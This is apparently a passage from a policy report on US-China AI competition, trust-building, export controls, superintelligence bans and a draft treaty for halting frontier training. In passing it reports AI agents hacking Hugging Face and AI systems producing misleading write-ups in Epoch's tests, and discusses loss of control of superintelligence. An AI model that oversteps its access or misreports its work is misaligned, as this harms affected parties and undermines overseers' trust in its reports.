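Chinese officials and state media have mostly responded to the entente idea by questioning its supporters' motives. When Amodei called in September for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead, the foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The commerce ministry has denied that Chinese companies distil American models on an industrial scale.

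*Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily, replies to Anthropic's May paper. It also attributes the paper to commercial interest, citing an estimate that Anthropic's models cost dozens of times more to use than DeepSeek's. It suggests that Anthropic should cut its prices instead of hiring geopolitical analysts. Commercial interest may explain why Anthropic wrote the paper, but this argument does not address the paper's claims about surveillance or military power.

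The news site Guancha complained in the title of *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) that Americans drag China into every argument about slowing AI. The article points out that Amodei would slow down only as far as the lead of the United States and its allies allowed, while tightening restrictions on China. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that Amodei is asking China to accept second place before talks begin.

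Scholars have been more measured. Liu Shaoshan, of the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, also suspects a commercial motive but believes real questions of safety and national security are involved too, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026). In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy calls for the two countries to cooperate on developing and governing AI.

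*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), should interest Chinese strategists more than any other American proposal because it predicts how China would respond to an American bid for AI dominance. According to the paper, states will sabotage any rival's bid, and the threat of sabotage will deter such bids much as nuclear weapons deter attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reconstructs the argument, starting from the premise that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.

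There is little public sign that Chinese writers see it this way. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) analysed 61 mainland Chinese pieces about four Western works on advanced AI. Only six discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*, though one came from a state-backed think tank. Most of the 61 summarised the Western arguments without taking a side, and only 43 percent mentioned the rivalry between the United States and China. One translation of an Amodei essay replaced "Chinese Communist Party" with "large state entities".

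Duff thinks writers were probably censoring themselves, and that their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. Either explanation would make the silence poor evidence of what Chinese strategists think in private. The coverage does show that many Chinese readers have come across the argument that people could lose control of AI.

### Does China want applications or superintelligence?

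Some analysts think the Chinese government mainly wants to put AI to work in factories, hospitals and offices. Their best evidence is the AI+ initiative of August 2025, in which the State Council set adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI, not how capable it is. In Shanghai, Xi likewise grouped AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

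Di Dongsheng thinks Americans are waiting for AI to achieve something like divine enlightenment, while the Chinese, who in his view do not believe in gods, want it to be a skilled craftsman. This cultural explanation is weak, and Di concedes that companies such as DeepSeek pursue general AI. Wanting AI to be widely adopted also doesn't guarantee that it will be. Jeffrey Ding points out in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

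Others think the Chinese government is intent on reaching the AI frontier. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Two years later, Xi's speech on chips also called for China to gain a first-mover advantage. Anthropic says the Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. It also says the Chinese army is already buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

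Chinese companies are much more explicit than their government about pursuing AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap in which AGI is only a starting point. AI would first learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. Alibaba sells the cloud computing this would require, so Wu was also addressing customers and investors. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said that AGI is his goal.

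China's AI spending looks too small for a national race to superintelligence. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years and later said it would spend more. Amazon's capital spending was well over $100 billion in 2025 alone, although some of that went to warehouses. Xinhua's figure of 1.2 trillion yuan for China's core AI industries is much larger, but it covers more than 6,200 companies, few of which train frontier models. However, Chinese companies might spend far more if they could buy the chips, so their current spending doesn't prove that their aims are modest.

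Chinese laboratories' safety practices are just as ambiguous. According to Anthropic, none of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had disclosed, as of 2025, any tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests in these areas far less often than American models did. A laboratory that thinks it is making an ordinary product has little reason to run such tests, and one in a hurry to catch up may skip them. The government does take safety seriously on paper, and its AI safety framework of September 2025 lists loss of control among the risks.

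The most plausible reading is that China's government puts AI adoption first while also helping companies that aim for the frontier. That policy would leave it well placed to change course if it decided superintelligence was close, which is one reason its rivals find its intentions hard to judge.

### Did American controls slow China or harden it?

Chinese executives give the best evidence that the controls hurt. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge", and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Executives who want more chips have a reason to complain, but Chinese companies' behaviour supports their claims. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their main models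 in Southeast Asia to use chips they cannot buy at home.

Huawei's market share is growing, but a country can become more self-reliant while its total supply of computing power shrinks. To use invented numbers, suppose China buys 100 units of computing power a year from Nvidia and 10 from Huawei. If controls then cut Nvidia's sales to 5 while Huawei doubles its output to 20, Huawei's share rises from 9 to 80 percent, but China's total supply falls from 110 units to 25.

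It is harder to say how much the controls slowed Chinese models. China is only four to nine months behind the United States, partly because of smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and nobody knows where it would be without the controls.

Ding thinks the controls may backfire in the long run by encouraging supply chains that future controls cannot reach. He adds that tighter controls will make safety cooperation harder, especially if an agreement depends on monitoring devices built into chips. Chinese officials who believe that Washington uses chips to hold their country back would probably not welcome chips with American-designed monitors inside.

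American pressure led Chinese companies to go along with plans their government already had. It also almost certainly provoked retaliation, given the timing of China's bans on metal exports. There is much less evidence that the pressure changed Beijing's view of superintelligence, and Xi has still offered to cooperate on AI.

The controls have therefore slowed China but also made it more determined to stop relying on American chips, and relaxing them would not simply reverse that. Xi still asks for access to better American chips, but when Washington offered the deliberately weakened H20 in 2025, his regulators told companies to be wary of it. Beijing seems to want the best chips for as long as it needs them, without letting its companies depend on Nvidia again.

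## How rivals judge each other's intentions

In a trust dilemma, a government that would hold back if its rival did still has to guess whether the rival will. In RAND's model, when the added danger is high (c = 2), holding back is worth 0.4 more than accelerating if the rival also holds back, but 1.6 less if the rival accelerates. A government should therefore hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 80 percent likely to do the same.

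This threshold is 1.6 divided by c, so greater fear lowers it. If the danger doubled to c = 4, the threshold would fall to 40 percent. Two governments that were both very afraid of losing control of AI could cooperate while trusting each other very little. When they are less afraid, the choice depends mostly on what each believes about the other.

### Two ways to misjudge a rival

A government can underestimate or overestimate its rival's hostility. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes a model of each mistake. In the deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates how willing others are to fight, often because their concessions looked like weakness. In the spiral model, two states that want only security exaggerate each other's hostility. Each arms to protect itself, and the other takes this as proof of bad intentions.

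The two models lead to opposite advice, because firmness prevents war in the deterrence model and helps to cause it in the spiral model. Jervis thinks people who argue over the models mostly disagree about what a particular state wants, so theory alone is not enough to decide how to treat China.

He also thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own aims are peaceful assume that everyone else knows it too. In 1950, as American troops advanced towards the Chinese border in Korea, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that America was no threat. When China did intervene, American leaders attributed this to unremitting hostility.

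The former Pentagon official Richard Perle argued that the United States should build up its arms whenever it was unsure of Soviet intentions, because if the Soviets turned out to be peaceful, the only loss would be wasted money. People make the same argument for racing to build AI. It leaves out the possibility that a peaceful rival will feel threatened and arm as well.

Rising tension does not prove that two countries have misunderstood each other. The United States and Japan grew steadily more hostile in the 1930s because Japan was determined to dominate China and the United States was determined to stop it.

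According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, concessions are more dangerous if the rival is strong, knows that it is an aggressor, or would gain resources that help it take more. Advanced chips are such a resource, so a mistaken concession on chip exports would be hard to undo. A limit on training that binds both countries gives the rival no such resource.

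### What makes a signal believable

Kydd (2000) developed a theory of how suspicious states can reassure each other. Kydd treats trust as the probability a state assigns to its rival returning cooperation rather than exploiting it. A costly signal is a step that is much harder for an untrustworthy state to take than for a trustworthy one, while cheap talk is very easy for both.

Suppose American officials think there is a 50 percent chance that China is trustworthy. China then does something that 80 percent of trustworthy governments would do, but only 20 percent of untrustworthy ones. In 100 such cases, China would be trustworthy and take this step in 40, and untrustworthy and take it in 10. The chance that China is trustworthy therefore rises to 40 in 50, or 80 percent. This just reaches RAND's threshold, if a trustworthy China would certainly hold back and an untrustworthy one never would.

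If China instead makes a statement that 95 percent of trustworthy governments and 90 percent of untrustworthy ones would make, the chance that it is trustworthy rises only to about 51 percent. It would take 26 such statements to reach 80 percent, even if each were independent of the others. China also has to trust the United States before it will hold back, so both countries need to send convincing signals.

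Kydd's most optimistic claim is that two states that want only security can always find such signals, however suspicious they are. They start by cooperating on something less important and move on to bigger things once that has gone well. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain that the first step must be large enough that a hostile state won't take it just to cheat later, but small enough that a peaceful state won't be afraid to take it.

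With the payoffs used to illustrate the theory, if two states each see a 25 percent chance that the other is peaceful, the first step must be worth between 50 and 100 percent of what is at stake later. If each state sees only a 10 percent chance, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 percent.

This result may not hold for AI, because a state could gain enormously by cheating at the end. If that gain were ten times as large and nothing else changed, a hostile state in the 25 percent example would cooperate in any first step that a peaceful state would risk. Patell and Guest therefore doubt that early sacrifices would reassure anyone. Their pessimism is most convincing if an AI lead would be decisive. Otherwise, Kydd's gradual approach has a better chance.

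Yoder and Haynes also tested the theory in a laboratory. Players recognised peaceful partners best when the first step was medium-sized, as Kydd predicted. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust made cooperation harder even where it should not have mattered. Governments have more time and information than players in an experiment, but the result is still discouraging for governments that start with as little trust as Washington and Beijing.

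The table applies the theory to some steps a government could take on AI.

| Step | Cost if it wants only security | Cost if it wants dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that people must control AI | Almost none | Almost none |
| Sharing safety research | Small | Small |
| Opening its largest data centres to foreign inspectors | Some loss of secrets | Exposure of any secret project |
| Capping training below what it could already do | Falls behind if the rival does not follow | Gives up the lead it wants |
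| Passing a law that lets courts stop its own companies | Slower products | Less freedom to race |

Rendall and colleagues suggest that sharing safety research would signal a wish to avoid a race. They point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing is a good idea, but it reveals little about intentions. No state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so even a government seeking dominance has a reason to share.

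A cap on training would be more informative, but only if it stopped a country from doing something it could otherwise do. China would give up little by promising not to train models for which it lacks the chips. The United States has the chips, so it would give up more by making the same promise, and rivals could learn more about its aims.

### Cold War judgments, right and wrong

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the standard example of the danger of trusting a rival's signature on a treaty. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a convention banning these weapons, then greatly expanded its secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention had no inspections, so a state that planned to cheat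 had little to lose by signing.

The Soviets misjudged the Americans too. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and the United States destroyed its stocks, but Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet programme, said he had believed the Americans still had a secret programme until he toured their sites in 1991. Nixon's decision was sincere, but the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones, so giving them up may not have looked like much of a sacrifice.

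Americans made the opposite mistake in the late 1950s, when many feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. He meant to deter the Americans, but the boast helped persuade them to arm. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of these missiles, but the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for this weakness.

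The United States and the Soviet Union made arms control work while they were still enemies. They signed their first treaties limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences in May 1972, while the United States was bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The Soviets later broke the missile defence treaty by building a forbidden radar, which American satellites spotted. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived the cheating because one radar could not change the balance of power.

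*Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg, 1999) describes the end of the Cold War as a process of growing trust, which Mikhail Gorbachev's actions helped to create. In 1987 he agreed to a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, with inspectors watching. In 1988 he announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks, so withdrawing them was a costly signal in Kydd's sense.

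### Two readings of China

Anthropic argues that Chinese leadership in AI would threaten other countries, and its evidence is mostly about conduct. The Chinese government has used facial recognition and communications surveillance to repress people in Xinjiang. It hacks foreign companies and governments, and its army's strategists hope that AI will help them overtake the American military. Chinese companies smuggle chips and distil American models.

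Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree. People who hold this view cite China's official plans and the absence of steps that a race would require. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, points out that the AI+ plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's compute.

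Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke made a similar case in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and they found no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project. They also cited China's steps on safety, including work on a national AI law and the launch of a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

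The two sides are partly answering different questions. Repression in Xinjiang is strong evidence of how the Communist Party might use advanced AI, but weak evidence that it is racing to build a superintelligence. Chip smuggling is also weak evidence of a race, because a company that only wanted to sell a better chatbot would need the chips too. A government that was not racing to build AGI could still use it ruthlessly if a Chinese company built it.

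Official silence about AGI is also weak evidence that China is not racing, since a government that was racing would have good reason to keep quiet to avoid tighter chip controls. The lack of centralised compute is better evidence because a huge project would be hard to hide. But it shows only that China has not started a national project, and Beijing could start one later. The public evidence therefore favours Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of what China is doing now, but it does not show that China would keep an agreement to hold back.

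### How reliable does America look from Beijing?

By the same test, the American government is not clearly racing to AGI either. It has not taken over its companies' compute or set up a Manhattan Project, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". *The Wire China* article says the real race is between American companies.

American official documents are far more alarming than Chinese ones. The 2025 AI Action Plan announces a race for "global dominance" in its opening line. Amodei has talked of military superiority and an "eternal 1991", a year Chinese officials associate with the Soviet Communist Party's loss of power. Katzke and Futerman argue that this talk gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security.

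American conduct is harder to read. The United States would restrict chips with military uses whether it wanted only security or dominance. Even the H200 sales could be meant to conciliate China or to keep it dependent. Washington also tightened its chip rules three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, which Beijing could take as bad faith or as routine bargaining. Excluding Chinese institutions from the international network of AI safety institutes is more damaging to trust, because it closed off a way to cooperate on safety.

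Chinese leaders must also consider whether the next president would keep a promise. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Suppose Chinese leaders are 90 percent sure that the current president would keep an AI agreement, and 85 percent sure that the next one would too if the current one did. They would then be only about 77 percent sure that the agreement would last through both presidencies, which is below the 80 percent threshold. A treaty approved by the Senate, or a law that Congress would have to repeal, might reassure them more than a president's word.

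### How talk of a race can start one

In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended that the United States start such a project.

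Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race story dangerous because it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. This could happen even if neither country's aims changed. Suppose China starts out 85 percent sure the United States would hold back, so it holds back too. If American speeches and company lobbying lower its confidence to 75 percent, accelerating becomes its better option under RAND's payoffs. Americans then see China accelerating and conclude that the speeches were right.

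Talk of dominance can also weaken people in China who want restraint. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the opening line of the American plan made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. In the United States, critics attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American technology controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

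American talk did not create the whole rivalry, though, and there is little sign so far that it has pushed Beijing into a national race to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger as a warning about what could happen than as an explanation of the past ten years.

Jervis advises governments that cannot be sure of a rival's intentions to choose policies that will not fail disastrously if they guess wrong. The United States could keep its chip controls and protect its models from theft while offering to cap its training runs if China caps its own. It would also need to detect cheating early. In RAND's example, if early detection reduced the U.S. loss when China cheats from 1.6 to 0.4, the United States would need to be only 50 percent sure that China would hold back before doing so itself.

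## Mutual restraint: agreeing to slow down or stop

One form of mutual restraint is a promise to cap training runs if China does the same. Other proposals would ban superintelligence or particular capabilities, or slow development without a written agreement.

| Form of restraint | What stops | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on superintelligence | Any project that aims to build it | Nobody knows how close a given project is |
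| Cap on training compute | Training runs above a set size | Better methods get more out of the same compute |
| Ban on named capabilities, such as AI improving itself | Systems that have the capability | Developers may discover it only after training |
| Tacit slowdown | Whatever each side sees the other give up | The sides never agree on what counts as a breach |
| Unilateral restraint | One country's projects, in the hope that rivals follow | A rival may use the time to catch up |

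Governments have limited nuclear testing both informally and by treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within two months the three countries had signed a treaty banning all tests except underground ones, which were hard to detect. Kennedy's promise carried little risk, because he would soon have known about a Soviet test in the atmosphere and could have resumed American ones. By contrast, a country that paused AI development might not notice a rival's training run for months.

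*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A president who wanted to test China's interest could risk less of the US lead by announcing a two-month halt and extending it only if China joined.

### American proposals for a ban

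In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a unilateral ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues recount. But the statement does not limit the ban to one country. The ban could last a very long time, because researchers disagree widely about the danger and the statement does not specify who would decide when they have reached a consensus.

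On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because the definition includes AI that can "match" people, the ban would also cover AGI. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

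The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait. Such traits include the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Another is the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that Sanders and Casar say today's models can already do this, so by their own account the bill would outlaw models that companies now use. Some supporters may want that, but it goes much further than banning a future superintelligence.

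Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. Congress would first have to define recursive self-improvement, which the September bill does not do. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, announced by Rep. Whitesides's office, is milder. It would have the federal standards agency track how far AI is improving itself.

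Sanders had already tried a cruder approach in March, when he introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would slow AI companies without anyone having to define superintelligence.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the September bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but it would require American companies to stop whether or not China did. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause without a treaty.

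Voluntary restraint has been limited. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office notes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their systems outran their safeguards, but says none has taken meaningful steps to do so. OpenAI did pause model training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the companies say that none of them can sustain a long halt alone. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to agree on a common pace.

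### A draft treaty for a halt

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to write restraint into a treaty, and borrowed from agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. A far more detailed draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

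The United States and China would run MIRI's draft agreement through a two-member Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. Each member would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work, and its director could change the limits for up to 30 days in an emergency. The draft measures training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
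| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Other runs above 10²² operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve |
| Below 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |

DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, which it released in 2024, so the cap is well below the compute used to train today's frontier models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

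Owners of chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to move them to declared facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train small models, but training forbidden ones would be impractical.

Companies could keep running existing models and apply for exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Governments would ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to police.

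### Four premises

The argument for a halt rests on four premises:

1. Losing control of a superintelligence would harm every country, including the one that built it.
2. The United States and China would each rather both stop than both race.
3. Each could catch the other cheating in time to respond.
4. A pause can end well.

The first premise is the easiest to accept, at least when the danger is human extinction. Scher and colleagues think a halt would also appeal to people who worry about unemployment, terrorism or war. But those other dangers are less evenly shared, and a government might welcome an unstable military balance if it expected to benefit from it.

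The second premise is false for a government that fears losing the race more than losing control. Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand that the chance of extinction may be around 10 percent. But Trump has heard many such warnings, and in September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A halt would also require America to give up its lead. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that require less of each side.

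The third premise requires that inspectors can detect a secret project, which is a technical question, and that other countries have enough time to respond. Under the assumptions behind the 16-chip limit, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. A run a hundred times larger would take about 12 days. A government that openly abandoned the agreement could therefore train a forbidden model before other countries had agreed on sanctions.

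Scher and colleagues accept this risk of breakout so that people can keep using existing AI. If governments destroyed the chips and dismantled the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. That would be much safer but much harder to negotiate.

### Who would have to join

An agreement between only the United States and China would delay the problem but not solve it. Scher and colleagues think the next most advanced country would probably catch up with today's best AI in a couple of years. They want nearly every country to join, and they compare their draft agreement with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty is useful even though India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside it and North Korea left. But a ban on superintelligence might fail if even one country stayed out or left and built it.

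The chip supply chain makes the problem more manageable. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips used in AI. A country that could not buy these chips, or the Dutch and Japanese machines needed to make its own, would struggle to train a frontier model. The agreement would therefore depend on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan almost as much as on China.

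Taiwan is hard to include in an agreement because Beijing would not accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

As a member, China could normally buy AI chips from other members, so the main American chip controls would end. Sales of chipmaking equipment would still need approval from both Washington and Beijing. In exchange, China would have to let inspectors into its chip factories and give up its hope of overtaking the United States.

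Countries that stayed out would normally be unable to buy any AI chips. This would give them a strong reason to join, but many would resent it. A rule written by the two leading AI powers would look like the denial of technology that Pakistan warned the Security Council about.

### What would punish defection

Punishment under MIRI's agreement would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. It would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat was gone, and it could not use the emergency to annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

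This could work against a small country, but is much less convincing against the United States or China. The Executive Council decides by consensus, so each could veto sanctions against itself, and even a surprise inspection of its own territory. If one did, the other would have to act alone against a nuclear power, which might well ignore its promise not to retaliate.

Bernard Baruch tried to avoid this problem in 1946 by denying the great powers a veto over punishment, but the Soviet Union refused. Keeping the veto makes MIRI's agreement easier to join and harder to enforce. In practice, each side's main protection would be its ability to start racing again, which would protect it less if the other had secretly got far ahead.

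### What keeps improving during a pause

A fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take 10²² after a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in a week without anyone's approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two years of typical progress.

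This is why the draft would ban research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues think such a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But AI agents can now do part of this research, though Epoch's tests suggest they still cannot replace good researchers. If the agents improve, governments will learn little about who could break the ban by counting people.

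Hardware is easier to control. The Executive Council could limit how many AI chips factories make each year, and stop production wherever inspectors could not track the output. Delay makes all of this harder, because every year adds more chips for inspectors to find. Scher and colleagues also warn that once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train it. Their draft does not yet include such controls on use. The gap looks serious, since Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads part of the company's research.

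### The costs of waiting

A pause would delay any cures that more advanced AI might discover. Suppose superintelligence would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. A ten-year pause would then result in 60 million additional deaths. If the pause also reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. But if superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, the pause would have to reduce the risk by nearly four points to save as many lives as it lost. Existing models and exemptions for medical AI would prevent some of the deaths caused by the pause.

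There would be economic costs too. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, so a sudden halt could hurt people who have never used it.

Enforcement would also concentrate power. Governments would track chips, monitor researchers and decide which experiments were legal. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who expects slow progress would be accepting a large concentration of power to guard against a distant danger. Americans might also object to needing a Chinese inspector's permission to train a medium-sized model.

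### How would a pause end?

Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades. They would lift it only after researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Governments would also need controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build more advanced AI.

AI companies hope AI can do much of the safety research. If it can, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGI systems would be both capable enough to solve the problem and safe enough to trust. The misleading write-ups in Epoch's tests support their doubts, although better supervision might make such systems useful sooner than they expect.

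Successful safety research would weaken a pause by reducing the fear that holds it together. If leaders consider losing control of superintelligence nine times as bad as winning is good, neither side gains by breaking a mutual pause while the risk of losing control is above 10 percent. If research cut that risk from 20 percent to 5, superintelligence would be safer to build, but each side would want to build it first. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect that in a longer game, pausing would stop being rational once extra safety was worth less than getting ahead of the rival.

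The governments would therefore have to agree on how to end the pause before their fear faded. A shared project, or a firm promise to share the benefits, would make going first less valuable. Without either, the pause could end in a race that both countries had spent years preparing for.

### Restraint without a slowdown

Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes restraint in how countries treat each other. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also show that it does not intend to use AI to subjugate others. Both countries would continue to develop AI, and could cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

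Mazarr would back these assurances with better intelligence on Chinese progress and enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. The most important part of his plan is resilience, which includes stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure, and data centres that are hard to find or destroy. He offers this as an alternative to the threats of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he thinks would put both sides on a hair trigger.

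Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance frightens a rival into attacking. It would offer little protection if a fast takeoff led to loss of control. It also conflicts with MIRI's draft, because he wants to hide and disperse data centres, while Scher and colleagues want to gather chips in known places where others can inspect or disable them. A government that followed Mazarr's advice for several years would find it harder to join a halt.

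Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), want the United States to get through the transition without disaster and keep as many options open as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* proposes making the US AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons, so that nobody would gain much by attacking.

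This approach is sensible for a government that does not know which forecast to believe, and it does not need China's consent. It offers much better protection against a hostile state than against a hostile superintelligence. Stronger networks and backup systems would help with many AI accidents, but if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, no country could survive the loss of control they fear.

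## Can compliance be verified?

Supporters of restraint and supporters of racing often agree that their dispute depends on verification, or how countries check whether others are keeping an agreement. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). In the RAND example, early detection lowered the confidence a government needs in its rival from 80 to 50 percent. But a government that wants to dominate its rival might refuse even a perfectly verifiable deal.

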